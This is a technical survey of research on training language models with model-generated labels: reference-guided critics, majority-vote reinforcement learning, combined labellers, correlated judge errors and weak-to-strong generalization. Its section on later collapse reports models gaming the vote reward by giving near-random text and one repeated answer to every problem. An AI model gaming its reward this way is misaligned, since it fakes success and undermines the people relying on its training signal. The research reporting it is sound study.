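If a judge misreads a certain kind of pair in the same way on every attempt, the filter rejects all of its verdicts and drops the pair. The remaining data are clean, but they include none of the pairs that the judge always gets wrong. The filter therefore works best on pairs that the judge sometimes gets right, where training can make the better reasoning more common.

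### Critics that see a solution only while labelling

A verdict has two possible values, so a judge can reach the right one by luck. A critique is harder to filter because it has to locate a mistake and explain it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* with a method called SCRIT. They showed the critic, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a correct solution while it wrote its training data, and took the solution away afterwards.

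When Qwen criticised solutions to mathematics problems without a reference solution, it often approved wrong steps without really checking them. When given a reference, it first described the reference's main ideas, then checked the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error. It then stated whether the solution was right and where it went wrong, and wrote a correction. The reference could use a different method from the solution under review, because different solutions to a problem tend to rely on the same concepts.

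The researchers filtered the data in several steps:

- They began with 452,000 problems with answers, and had seven other models write one solution to each.
- They kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, so that every critique could have a reference. This left 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.
- Qwen criticised and corrected each solution with a reference in view. Then, without the reference, it checked its own correction, and the critique survived only if Qwen found no error there. About 342,000 critiques passed.
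- They balanced right and wrong solutions, which left 170,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen.

The check on corrections passed 91.8% of critiques on school arithmetic problems but only 27.1% on olympiad problems. Like the filter on verdicts, it removes the largest share of training data where the model is weakest.

Tang and colleagues measured how often the model reached the right answer after criticising and correcting a solution. Training raised this from 39.7% to 50.0% on solutions chosen to be wrong, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on an even mix of right and wrong ones. The model's score for finding the first wrong step, which combines its accuracy on right and wrong solutions, rose from 37.8 to 45.0.

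One of their comparisons shows how much the reference contributed. They trained separate critics on the same problems, with critiques written in different ways.

| How Qwen wrote the training critiques | Right after correction | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.0% | 37.8 |
| Without a reference | about 55.1% | about 38.7 |
| After adding a mistake to a correct solution | 49.0% | unstable |
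| With a reference solution | 58.3% | 45.1 |

Critiques written without a reference accounted for about two of the 5.3 points gained in correction and very little of the gain in finding errors. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the reference, which the critic had only while labelling.

The critic trained on planted mistakes became worse than the untrained model. Its labels were known by construction, like those for Mixtral's off-target answers, but Qwen kept planting the same few kinds of mistake, mainly arithmetic slips and mixed-up variables. Real solutions go wrong in more varied ways. Labels known by construction help only if the constructed flaws resemble the ones a supervisor will meet.

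In smaller runs with 10,000 examples, dropping the check on corrections lowered the score for correction by 0.8 points and the score for finding errors by 3.0. The check removed critiques in which Qwen approved every step and then rejected the final answer because it differed from the reference. Such critiques reach the right verdict without explaining what went wrong. Drawing problems from only two sources lowered both scores by 1.4 points, while taking all the solutions from a single model lowered them by at most one point. A larger share of correct solutions also hurt performance.

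The critic probably learned habits from this training, such as checking each step before approving it, since it could not have learned the solutions to new test problems. Training on mathematics also raised its accuracy on mixed science solutions from 52.8% to 61.4%, which a general habit would explain better than memorised content.

Tang and colleagues describe SCRIT as needing no external supervision, which is true of the critiques but not of the answer key. To build the key, they had a specialised mathematics model from the Qwen family solve the problems with tools, and kept the solutions that another specialised model scored highly. People checked 100 of the answers and found about 85% right. The key is an anchor because it came from outside the model in training, but its sources were closely related models that specialise in mathematics.

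Some of the wrong answers in the key would have dropped out, because a problem needed at least one solution that matched the key. However, three of the seven models that wrote solutions were also Qwen mathematics models, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. When a solution repeated a mistake in the key, it would serve as the reference, and the critic would learn to find fault with a correct solution.

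### Whether better criticism leads to better answers

A better judge is useful to its teacher only if the teacher's answers improve, and Wang and colleagues measured only how well the judge judged. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on a stronger model's labels and found that judges with similar test scores could produce very different models when used as the reward in training.

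SCRIT also directly tested whether the trained critic could correct its teacher, the original Qwen model. Accuracy against known answers was 61.7% when the original model criticised and corrected its own solutions, and only slightly higher, at 62.9%, when the trained critic corrected them. Nearly all of the 1.2-point gain came from one of the eight test sets, a collection of science and mathematics questions on which accuracy rose by 7.9 points. Accuracy fell on two of the others. Training helped far more with other models' mistakes than with Qwen's own, which are presumably the ones Qwen is most likely to accept as correct.

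A critic can also improve answers by choosing among them. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, trained a reward model called Critic-RM that writes a critique before giving its score. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote ten critiques of each answer, each with a mark out of ten. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the average mark was higher for the preferred one. They then either kept the critiques Llama itself rated best or had it summarise the critiques. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the filter checked the model's verdicts against preferences that were already known. Here most of those preferences came from people rather than from how the pairs were constructed, though for mathematics the preferred answer was the one that reached the right result.

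Critic-RM scored 90.5% on RewardBench, against 86.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs. Yu and colleagues then had the original 70B model write 16 answers to each question and had each reward model choose one. Critic-RM's choices scored higher. In another test, a small Llama model revised solutions to reasoning problems using critiques. It was right 74.3% of the time with critiques from the trained critic and 67.0% with critiques from the untrained 70B model. The critic improved on its starting point, but people supplied much of the standard it learned, and the smaller model made the corrections.

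In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) started the answering model and the critic from the same base model, then continued training only the critic. The answering model writes a solution, reads the critique and revises. An answer key supplies the reward during training, but the critic works without it afterwards.

Xi and colleagues first rewarded the critic only for the result of the revision, and this failed in two ways. When the reward depended on whether the revised answer was right, the critic became cautious, spoiling fewer right answers but fixing too few wrong ones. When the reward favoured turning wrong answers into right ones, the critic recommended too many changes and spoiled more right answers. In both cases it got better at recognising either right or wrong solutions and worse at recognising the other kind. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages.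 In the first, they reward the critic only for correctly judging whether a solution is right. In the second, they also reward it when the revision is right, and a penalty keeps it close to the critic produced by the first stage.

The next table gives results for the version with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned critic learned by imitating 6,000 critiques.

| Test | First answer | With fine-tuned critic | With two-stage critic |
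|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school problems) | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

On MATH, the critic's verdicts on solutions were right 85.2% of the time after both stages, compared with 67.6% for the fine-tuned critic. On AQuA, revision with the fine-tuned critic made the answers worse, as would be expected if a critic often judges right answers to be wrong.

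These gains could come from the answer key alone, which developers can also use to train the answering model directly. Xi and colleagues tried this on MATH. Ordinary reinforcement learning brought the answering model to 49.8%, and voting over three attempts raised that to 52.4%. SCoRe, which trains a model to revise its own answers, reached 56.5%. Using a separate critic did better than both methods, but beat SCoRe by only two points. Developers can also attach the critic to other models, though it improved a much larger one by only about a point.

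Summaries have no answer key, so Xi and colleagues took the reward from an outside reward model, and again reported a gain. The same reward model also scored the final summaries, so this result doesn't show that readers would prefer them.

Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report larger improvements with the method that SCRIT introduced, in which the critic sees the solution only while labelling. They used one small model, Qwen3-8B, as both answerer and critic. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ an attempt and $y^\star$ the reference solution. Training reduces the distance $D$ between what the critic $V_\theta$ writes without the reference and what the same model, $V^\star$, writes with it:

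$$D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\big\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big)$$

The critic trains on text it generated itself, and the informed version supplies a target for each word. Reinforcement learning then rewards the critic for correct verdicts. Fine-tuning on finished critiques, as Tang and colleagues had done, brought no gain in this setting. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a critic trained that way does poorly once its own wording departs from the examples, but they don't claim this holds generally.

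They tested the critic on problems the model nearly always failed, with up to 20 rounds of criticism and revision. On hard mathematics problems, which Qwen3-8B had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, accuracy was 20.6% with the untrained model as critic and 27.4% with the trained one. On hard science questions, accuracy was 11.5% for the first answer, 11.4% with the untrained critic and 42.4% with the trained one. The science result passes all three tests, since the trained critic beats both the first answer and the teacher's own correction on questions with known answers. But the training data included reference solutions, so the result doesn't show that a model's labels are enough by themselves.

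The critic's comments, as well as its verdicts, contributed to the improvement. When the researchers supplied the true verdict in every round, the untrained critic's comments raised accuracy on the hard mathematics problems by 5.2 points compared with simply saying that the solution seemed wrong. The trained critic's comments added another 3.2 points.

Wu and Raghunathan also used the critic to train the answering model. They took a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with criticism and revision in every attempt, still rewarding it for a right final answer. Across both levels of difficulty, the accuracy of its first answers rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. It reached 29.8% when the answering model acted as its own critic, without any reference solutions. Practice at revising therefore accounted for most of the gain in first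 answers, and the trained critic added only 1.4 points. The trained critic made a larger difference when the model continued to revise its answers after training, with accuracy of 43.3% compared with 39.4% without it.

Learning to judge can improve a model's answers even when the model doesn't revise them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen models only to say whether their own solutions were right. Across six mathematics tests, the largest model averaged 38.4%, against 38.9% for a copy trained to solve problems, and its solutions were about a quarter as long as the copy's. The two smaller models scored slightly higher than their solution-trained copies.

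Training to solve problems, by contrast, did little for the smallest model's judgement and made the middle one's worse. Nobody wrote critiques for this experiment, but a verdict earned a reward only if it agreed with a reference answer. Yang and colleagues point out in their survey that such answers keep human influence in the training even when no person reads the model's output. Chen and colleagues also left out every problem on which all of a model's attempts were wrong, so the models never practised judging the problems that were hardest for them.

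## Models trained on their own majority vote, and on several labellers

Most of the improvement in the critics that learned to correct models' answers came from reference solutions. Without such solutions, a developer can ask a model the same question many times and use its most common answer as the label. These labels add no outside information, so if training on them helps, the obvious explanation is averaging over the model's answers.

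### What a vote can remove

Suppose five labellers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k} = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837$$

Now suppose that all five labellers give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions but keep their average accuracy of 70%. On the remaining 80% of questions, each must be right 87.5% of the time. The majority is then right on 98.4% of those questions, or 78.7% of all questions (0.8 × 98.4%). Adding labellers with the same shared errors can raise the 98.4% towards 100%, but overall accuracy can't exceed 80%. With 25 labellers, the majority would be right about 98% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but just under 80% of the time with the shared errors.

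When one model answers the same question repeatedly, the shared errors are the questions on which its favourite answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these from errors due to sampling, where the vote happens to miss the model's favourite. If a model has a chance ρ of answering a two-option question correctly, the chance that a vote of m answers misses its favourite is at most

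$$e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}$$

As the number of answers m grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and the chance of any other result falls exponentially. If the model is right 60% of the time on a question, a vote of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If it is right 40% of the time, the same vote is right about 2% of the time, so voting produces a much worse label than a single answer would. You can't tell from the votes which case applies, because a wrong majority can be as large as a right one.

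### TTRL's gains

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this vote as a reward. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 answers to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label, so there is no separate supervisor. It then trains on half of the 64, each of which earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The model repeats the vote during training, so the labels change as it learns.

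The next table gives the accuracy of single answers before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
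| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |

Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve cases. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain there is about eight problems, but the gains on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, are too large to be due to chance.

Some of the improvement probably came from the model learning to finish its answers and state them clearly. Zuo and colleagues report results by difficulty for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words), against a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71.2% of the easiest problems, in an average of 624 tokens. The low initial score on the easiest problems and the long answers probably mean that the model was often running out of space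 or not giving a clear answer. Training on votes would fix that quickly, because only answers with a clear result can match the label.

The original model's majority vote is harder to beat than its single answers. Before training, a vote over 64 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, the model's single answers scored well above that, and a vote over 64 of them reached 85.2%. On AMC, the smaller model's single answers after training scored more than 20 points higher than a vote over 16 of its answers before training.

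Other experiments found a smaller lead over the vote. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained the same 7B model on test questions in nearly the same way, and the model's vote improved only modestly. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained another model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on its own votes for 20 steps and tested it on different problems. On MATH-500, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points, but the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. Training on true answers instead brought the vote to 84.5%. Training on its own votes mostly taught this model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

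### How wrong labels can still teach

At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the voted labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, which is how Zuo and colleagues explain the improvement. Even when the label is wrong, an answer that is wrong in a different way doesn't match it and so correctly earns 0.

This explanation is weaker than it looks, because most of the rewards can be correct even when every rewarded answer is wrong. Suppose that of 64 answers, 10 agree on a wrong result, 4 are right and the other 50 are scattered among different wrong results. The vote rewards the 10 and gives the rest 0, so 50 of the 64 rewards, or 78%, are correct. Giving every answer 0 would make 94% of the rewards correct but teach the model nothing.

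Wilson and colleagues give a better explanation: training on one problem changes the model's answers to others. Each training step adds up the adjustments from many problems and applies the total to the same parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. If the wrong labels push the parameters in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel. A hundred equal pushes add up to only about ten times one push if their directions are unrelated, but to a hundred times one push if they share a direction. The correct labels share a direction, so they dominate in a large batch.

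To test this, the researchers took correct rewards and reversed some of them, either at random or by a rule based on answer length. They then compared the direction of the resulting update with that of the update from the correct rewards. A score of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

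| Share of rewards reversed | Reversed at random | Reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The model's majority votes scored 1.00, so their errors behaved like random ones. An off-the-shelf reward model scored slightly but measurably lower, at 0.98, because it rates certain kinds of answer higher on every problem.

This also explains how a model can learn to solve problems on which its majority vote was wrong. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base's vote was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 training steps on other problems, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would have changed.

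Voting averages out errors that vary between attempts at one question. Training on many questions also averages out errors that recur on every attempt at one question, provided that they differ from question to question. A student can therefore exceed the 80% ceiling in the five-labeller example if the shared errors on the other 20% of questions follow no pattern, but if they do follow one, the student learns it.

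### The later collapse

The improvement does not last. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of problems and tested it on separate competition problems. On two of the collections, training on votes matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,000 harder problems, training on votes at first did as well as training on true answers, and reached about 75% of the latter's final performance. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped towards its maximum.

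By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. A model that answers "1" to everything gets the full reward, because its vote is always unanimous and every answer matches the label.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), including several of TTRL's developers, confirmed the pattern. They compared majority voting with four rewards based on a model's confidence in its own text, and tuned the training settings for each. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

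Training on votes stayed stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more the model always learned to exploit the reward. TTRL's test sets had between 30 and 500 questions, which helps explain why it mostly avoided collapse. In one run, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every vote was wrong, and the model still improved on other tests, as we would expect if unrelated errors cancel out.

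Whether training on majority votes helps also depends on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved with majority voting under long training. A general Qwen model improved for a while on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, which makes them a poor test of what the votes contribute.

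*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation of why more problems make collapse more likely. In its mathematical model, each problem has its own parameter, and all problems share another that moves every answer the same way, such as a bias towards a particular number. With N problems, each problem's own parameter receives 1/N of the training signal, so the separate answers settle more slowly as N grows. The shared parameter receives signal from every problem and grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N.

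While the separate answers are still unsettled, a chance bias towards one answer wins a few extra votes. The votes reward that answer and strengthen the bias. With enough problems, the bias takes over before the separate answers have settled. The critical number of problems is roughly

$$N_c \simeq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,G}$$

where δ is the size of the initial chance bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter moves each answer, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter. A confident model tolerates more problems, and in this simple model a sufficiently confident one never collapses.

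Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts based on the network's starting state were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so the theory identifies a cause but doesn't yet provide a usable safety limit. Wilson and colleagues found a possible early sign of the same process in a language model. Over nine training steps, the errors from wrong votes added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

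### Attempts to prevent collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* tried three remedies. The simplest was to stop training when performance peaked. The researchers located the peak using true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, so this remedy still needed a little outside information. Another was to take all the labels from a frozen copy of the original model, which the model in training could not influence. Training became stable, and the model performed about as well as with updated labels. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, however, labels from the frozen model delivered far less of the useful update than fresh votes did, even though they were nearly as accurate.

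The third remedy kept only the easiest third of the problems. The model then improved through three passes over the data and did about as well as one trained on true answers to all of DAPO. It worked to select problems by how strongly the votes agreed, which requires no true answers. But this selection removes the hard problems, where a model most needs correcting.

Later methods refine how much weight each vote gets. *What If Consensus Lies?*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, describes methods that use graded labels instead of all-or-nothing ones. It proposes rewarding an answer only when agreement is strong, and also marking some answers as wrong. Wang and colleagues make training more cautious on questions where the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the best competing one in 24 of 30 comparisons. They say it addresses only sampling errors, because it still treats a decisive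 wrong majority as reliable.

Ding tried a bonus for giving varied answers across a batch of problems. The bonus suppressed the bias towards a single answer, but the network then collapsed along another shared direction and still lost accuracy.

He and colleagues had more success when they replaced the vote with a check. Their models combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether their own expressions did so. The judgements became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. The gain here came from labelling being easier than answering. Checking an expression takes only a little arithmetic, whereas finding one takes a search, so the model could reject an answer that it had given often.

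### Combining different models' labels

A developer can also collect votes from several models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Tousi, Farag and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Ephemeral Gully Detection In Remote Sensing Images*, did this to find small, temporary erosion channels that rain cuts into farmland. Two large models, which read both images and text, labelled about 18,000 places in Missouri, each from eight aerial images taken over 13 years. One model, Llama 3.2, did so twice, once with a single question and once with 15 questions about visible features. A program called Snorkel then estimated each labeller's accuracy from how the labels agreed with one another and combined the three sets into probabilities. A much smaller student model learned from those probabilities.

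Soil and plant scientists labelled about 500 other places as a test. The F1 score in the table combines the share of real gullies found with the share of reported gullies that were real.

| Source of the verdict | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, one question | 61% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.2, 15 questions | 57% | 0.66 |
| Qwen, one question | 65% | 0.72 |
| The three combined | 64% | 0.69 |
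| Student | 70% | 0.74 |

Tousi and colleagues report that the student beat every labeller by more than 5%. Its rounded accuracy is five points higher than the best labeller's, a difference of about 25 of the 500 places in the test, and their F1 scores differ by only 0.02. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about four points, so the lead is encouraging but uncertain.

The combined labels were slightly worse than Qwen's alone, so combining the labellers did not by itself produce the gain. The gain appeared only after a student had learned from thousands of places. The student may have smoothed out mistakes that varied from place to place, and its image-reading component had its own pretraining. The researchers did not train a student on Qwen's labels alone, so it is unclear whether the other labels helped.

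### Why accuracy does not settle a labeller's value

Snorkel weights labellers by their estimated accuracy, but accurate labellers are not always the best teachers. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for students that learn by a linear rule. Such a student can represent some patterns and not others. It copies a labeller's errors where they fit a pattern it can represent and filters out the rest. For the simplest students in the paper,

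$$\text{labeller's error} = C + F, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + C$$

where C is the part of the labeller's squared error that the student copies, F is the part it filters out, and A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Suppose one labeller has C = 1 and F = 8, and another has C = 4 and F = 0. The first has more than twice the error of the second, 9 against 4, but produces the better student.

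Li and Cai show that a developer with several labellers can't find the best mix from only their accuracies and the overlaps between their errors. The same accuracies and overlaps can lead to a wide range of results for the student, because they don't determine which errors it will copy. More unlabelled questions don't help either. In one example, two situations produce identical labels and identical students, but the best mix gives the first labeller a weight of 5/8 in one and 3/8 in the other.

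A few true labels can be enough to choose the weights for five labellers, because a developer needs to estimate at most four unknown quantities, however complex the student's representation of the data. These results are strong, but the proofs cover only squared error and linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data. The results therefore don't show how often a less accurate language model would be the better teacher.

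### How far language models' errors coincide

The value of a mixed team depends on how much its members' mistakes differ. Kohli (2026) measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the majority verdict of 100 people served as the correct answer.

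The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that k correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

As k grows, the result approaches 1/0.391, or about 2.6, so at this level of correlation even a thousand models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent votes.

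The panel was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The panel beat its average member by about 4.5 points but only tied with its best member, which scored 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More sophisticated methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights.

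Choosing models from different developers barely reduced the correlation between their errors. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini. When all the models reasoned before answering, their errors became more alike.

People often disagree about such sentence pairs, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a test with fixed answers that compared two replies to a request. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between four and six votes on the sentence tests. The crowdworkers in a team like the one that labelled *Aligner*'s data may therefore have added more independent judgement than a second language model did.

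Given these figures, averaging between models can explain little of a student's gains. A student of several models can still average across questions, but only where the shared errors have no common pattern, and some of them clearly do. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. About half of the mistakes on those pairs were false reports of a contradiction, although a contradiction was the correct answer for only 16.5% of all pairs. A student trained on this panel's labels would probably learn to report contradictions where there are none.

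## Students that outdo the teacher who labelled their data

A student doesn't always learn the mistakes in its labels, even when the labels come from a single teacher and haven't been corrected by voting. Image recognition researchers reported this several years before ChatGPT. In the simplest version, the teacher and student are the same size.

### Self-distillation

Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained a network to sort small photographs into 100 categories. They then trained a second network of the same design, from a fresh random start, to reproduce the first one's outputs, a method called self-distillation. The teacher got 18.25% of unseen photographs wrong and the student 16.95%. Students beat their teachers at all four sizes of this design, by 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. On an easier test with ten categories, five of eight students did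 better than their teachers and three did slightly worse.

The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for all 100 categories, which contain more information than a single label. For example, the teacher might give a photograph of a wolf 90% for wolf and 8% for dog, which indicates that the two look alike. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities of every category except the top one, the 1.3-point gain shrank to 0.4 points.

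Human labels reached the student too, so the result is not the counterexample to the information argument that it seems to be. The teachers generally classified every training photograph correctly, so their top choice was almost always the human label. In the language models that Furlanello and colleagues tested, the teachers fitted their training text far less well, and self-distillation worked only when the student was also trained on the true next words.

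Averaging the predictions of several generations of students lowered the error further. But *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports that averaging models trained independently from scratch worked better on the ten-category test. This is presumably because successive generations share more of their mistakes.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked what happens when the student is far more capable than the teacher. The teacher stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on true labels and had it label new examples, then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on true labels and used its score as the ceiling for the student's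 performance.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

In one experiment the teacher was AlexNet, an old image network that classified 56.6% of photographs correctly. The student, built on a network that had learned from images without any labels, reached 60.7%, and its ceiling was 63.7%. It therefore recovered 4.1 of the 7.1 points between the teacher's accuracy and its own ceiling, a PGR of about 58%. A stronger student with the same teacher reached 64.2%, but its PGR was 41.5% because its ceiling was 74.9%. A more accurate student can have a lower PGR because PGR measures each student's gain relative to its own ceiling.

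The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Best move in chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some closely matched pairs | passing the labels through models of intermediate size |
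| Which of two chatbot replies people preferred | about 10%, almost never above 20% | first training the student to predict the text of the replies: 10 to 20 points more |

Recovery was weakest on the last of the three tasks, reward modelling, which is the closest to a supervisor's job. Burns and colleagues list the reason among their open questions.

The method that rewards confidence replaces the teacher's label with a weighted average of that label and the student's own answer, after rounding the student's answer to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's answer eventually reached 75%. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's answer rounds to "yes", the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. This trains the student to be more confident when it disagrees with the teacher, which helps when the student is right. With smaller students,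 the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Without that method, students tended to learn their teachers' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires true labels. In chess, some students of very weak teachers performed worse than the same model with no puzzle training, since pretraining had already included chess games.

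The students' gains over their teachers probably came mostly from pretraining. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining data very likely included material resembling many of the language tasks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by training on the labels of a teacher that is 70% accurate, if the two are right about different questions. The labels show the student what the task is and correct some of its mistakes, while the student stays right on some questions that the teacher gets wrong.

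### Why some mistakes do not stick

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives conditions under which a student must overrule its teacher. In the paper's example, the teacher is a rule about two words. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. The student is a simple classifier whose input is a pretrained network's numerical summary of the review.

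Such a student can outdo the rule in two ways. In pseudolabel correction, it correctly classifies reviews that the rule mislabelled. In coverage expansion, it correctly classifies reviews that contain neither word, even though it trained on none of them.

The rule labels a given review the same way every time, so its mistakes aren't random. Whether a student corrects a mistake depends on how the rule labels similar reviews. For example, the rule labels the positive review "the horrible villain is a joy to watch" as negative, but it correctly labels a close paraphrase, "the incredible villain is a joy to watch". A student that treats paraphrases alike has to disagree with the rule about one of them. If most of the similar reviews have the right label, the student fits its training data better by correcting the mistake, because copying it would mean contradicting many correct labels.

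The theorem needs four assumptions:

- Within each true class, the teacher mislabels fewer than half of the examples it labels.
- The student gives most inputs the same label as most of their neighbours, such as their paraphrases.
- Correctly labelled examples have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. Lang and colleagues call this expansion and measure it by a number c. Any large enough share of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones. The condition only has to hold for sets of examples that this kind of student could pick out.
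- The student fits the teacher's labels reasonably well.

Let α be the teacher's error rate within a class and d the share of the teacher's labels there that the student contradicts. For a student that always treats neighbours alike, the bound is

$$\text{student's error} \le d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Suppose the teacher is wrong on 10% of examples and the student disagrees with 10% of its labels. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 8%. If c is zero, the bound is 20%, which does not guarantee an improvement on the teacher. When the student disagrees with the teacher as often as the teacher is wrong, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if c is above two thirds.

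The arrangement of a teacher's mistakes can matter as much as their number. Suppose a teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 positive reviews. If the mistakes are scattered, about nine in ten of the reviews most similar to a typical mislabelled one are labelled correctly, so a student that treats similar reviews alike will correct most of the mistakes. If the 100 are instead all the reviews written in an ironic tone, the reviews most similar to them are also ironic and mislabelled. The student can then learn that ironic praise is negative while still treating similar reviews alike. Nothing in its training data corrects this, so it gets the same 100 reviews wrong.

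Pretraining can still break up such a cluster. If it has taught the student to group ironic praise with sincere praise, rather than to group texts by tone, the ironic reviews will have correctly labelled neighbours.

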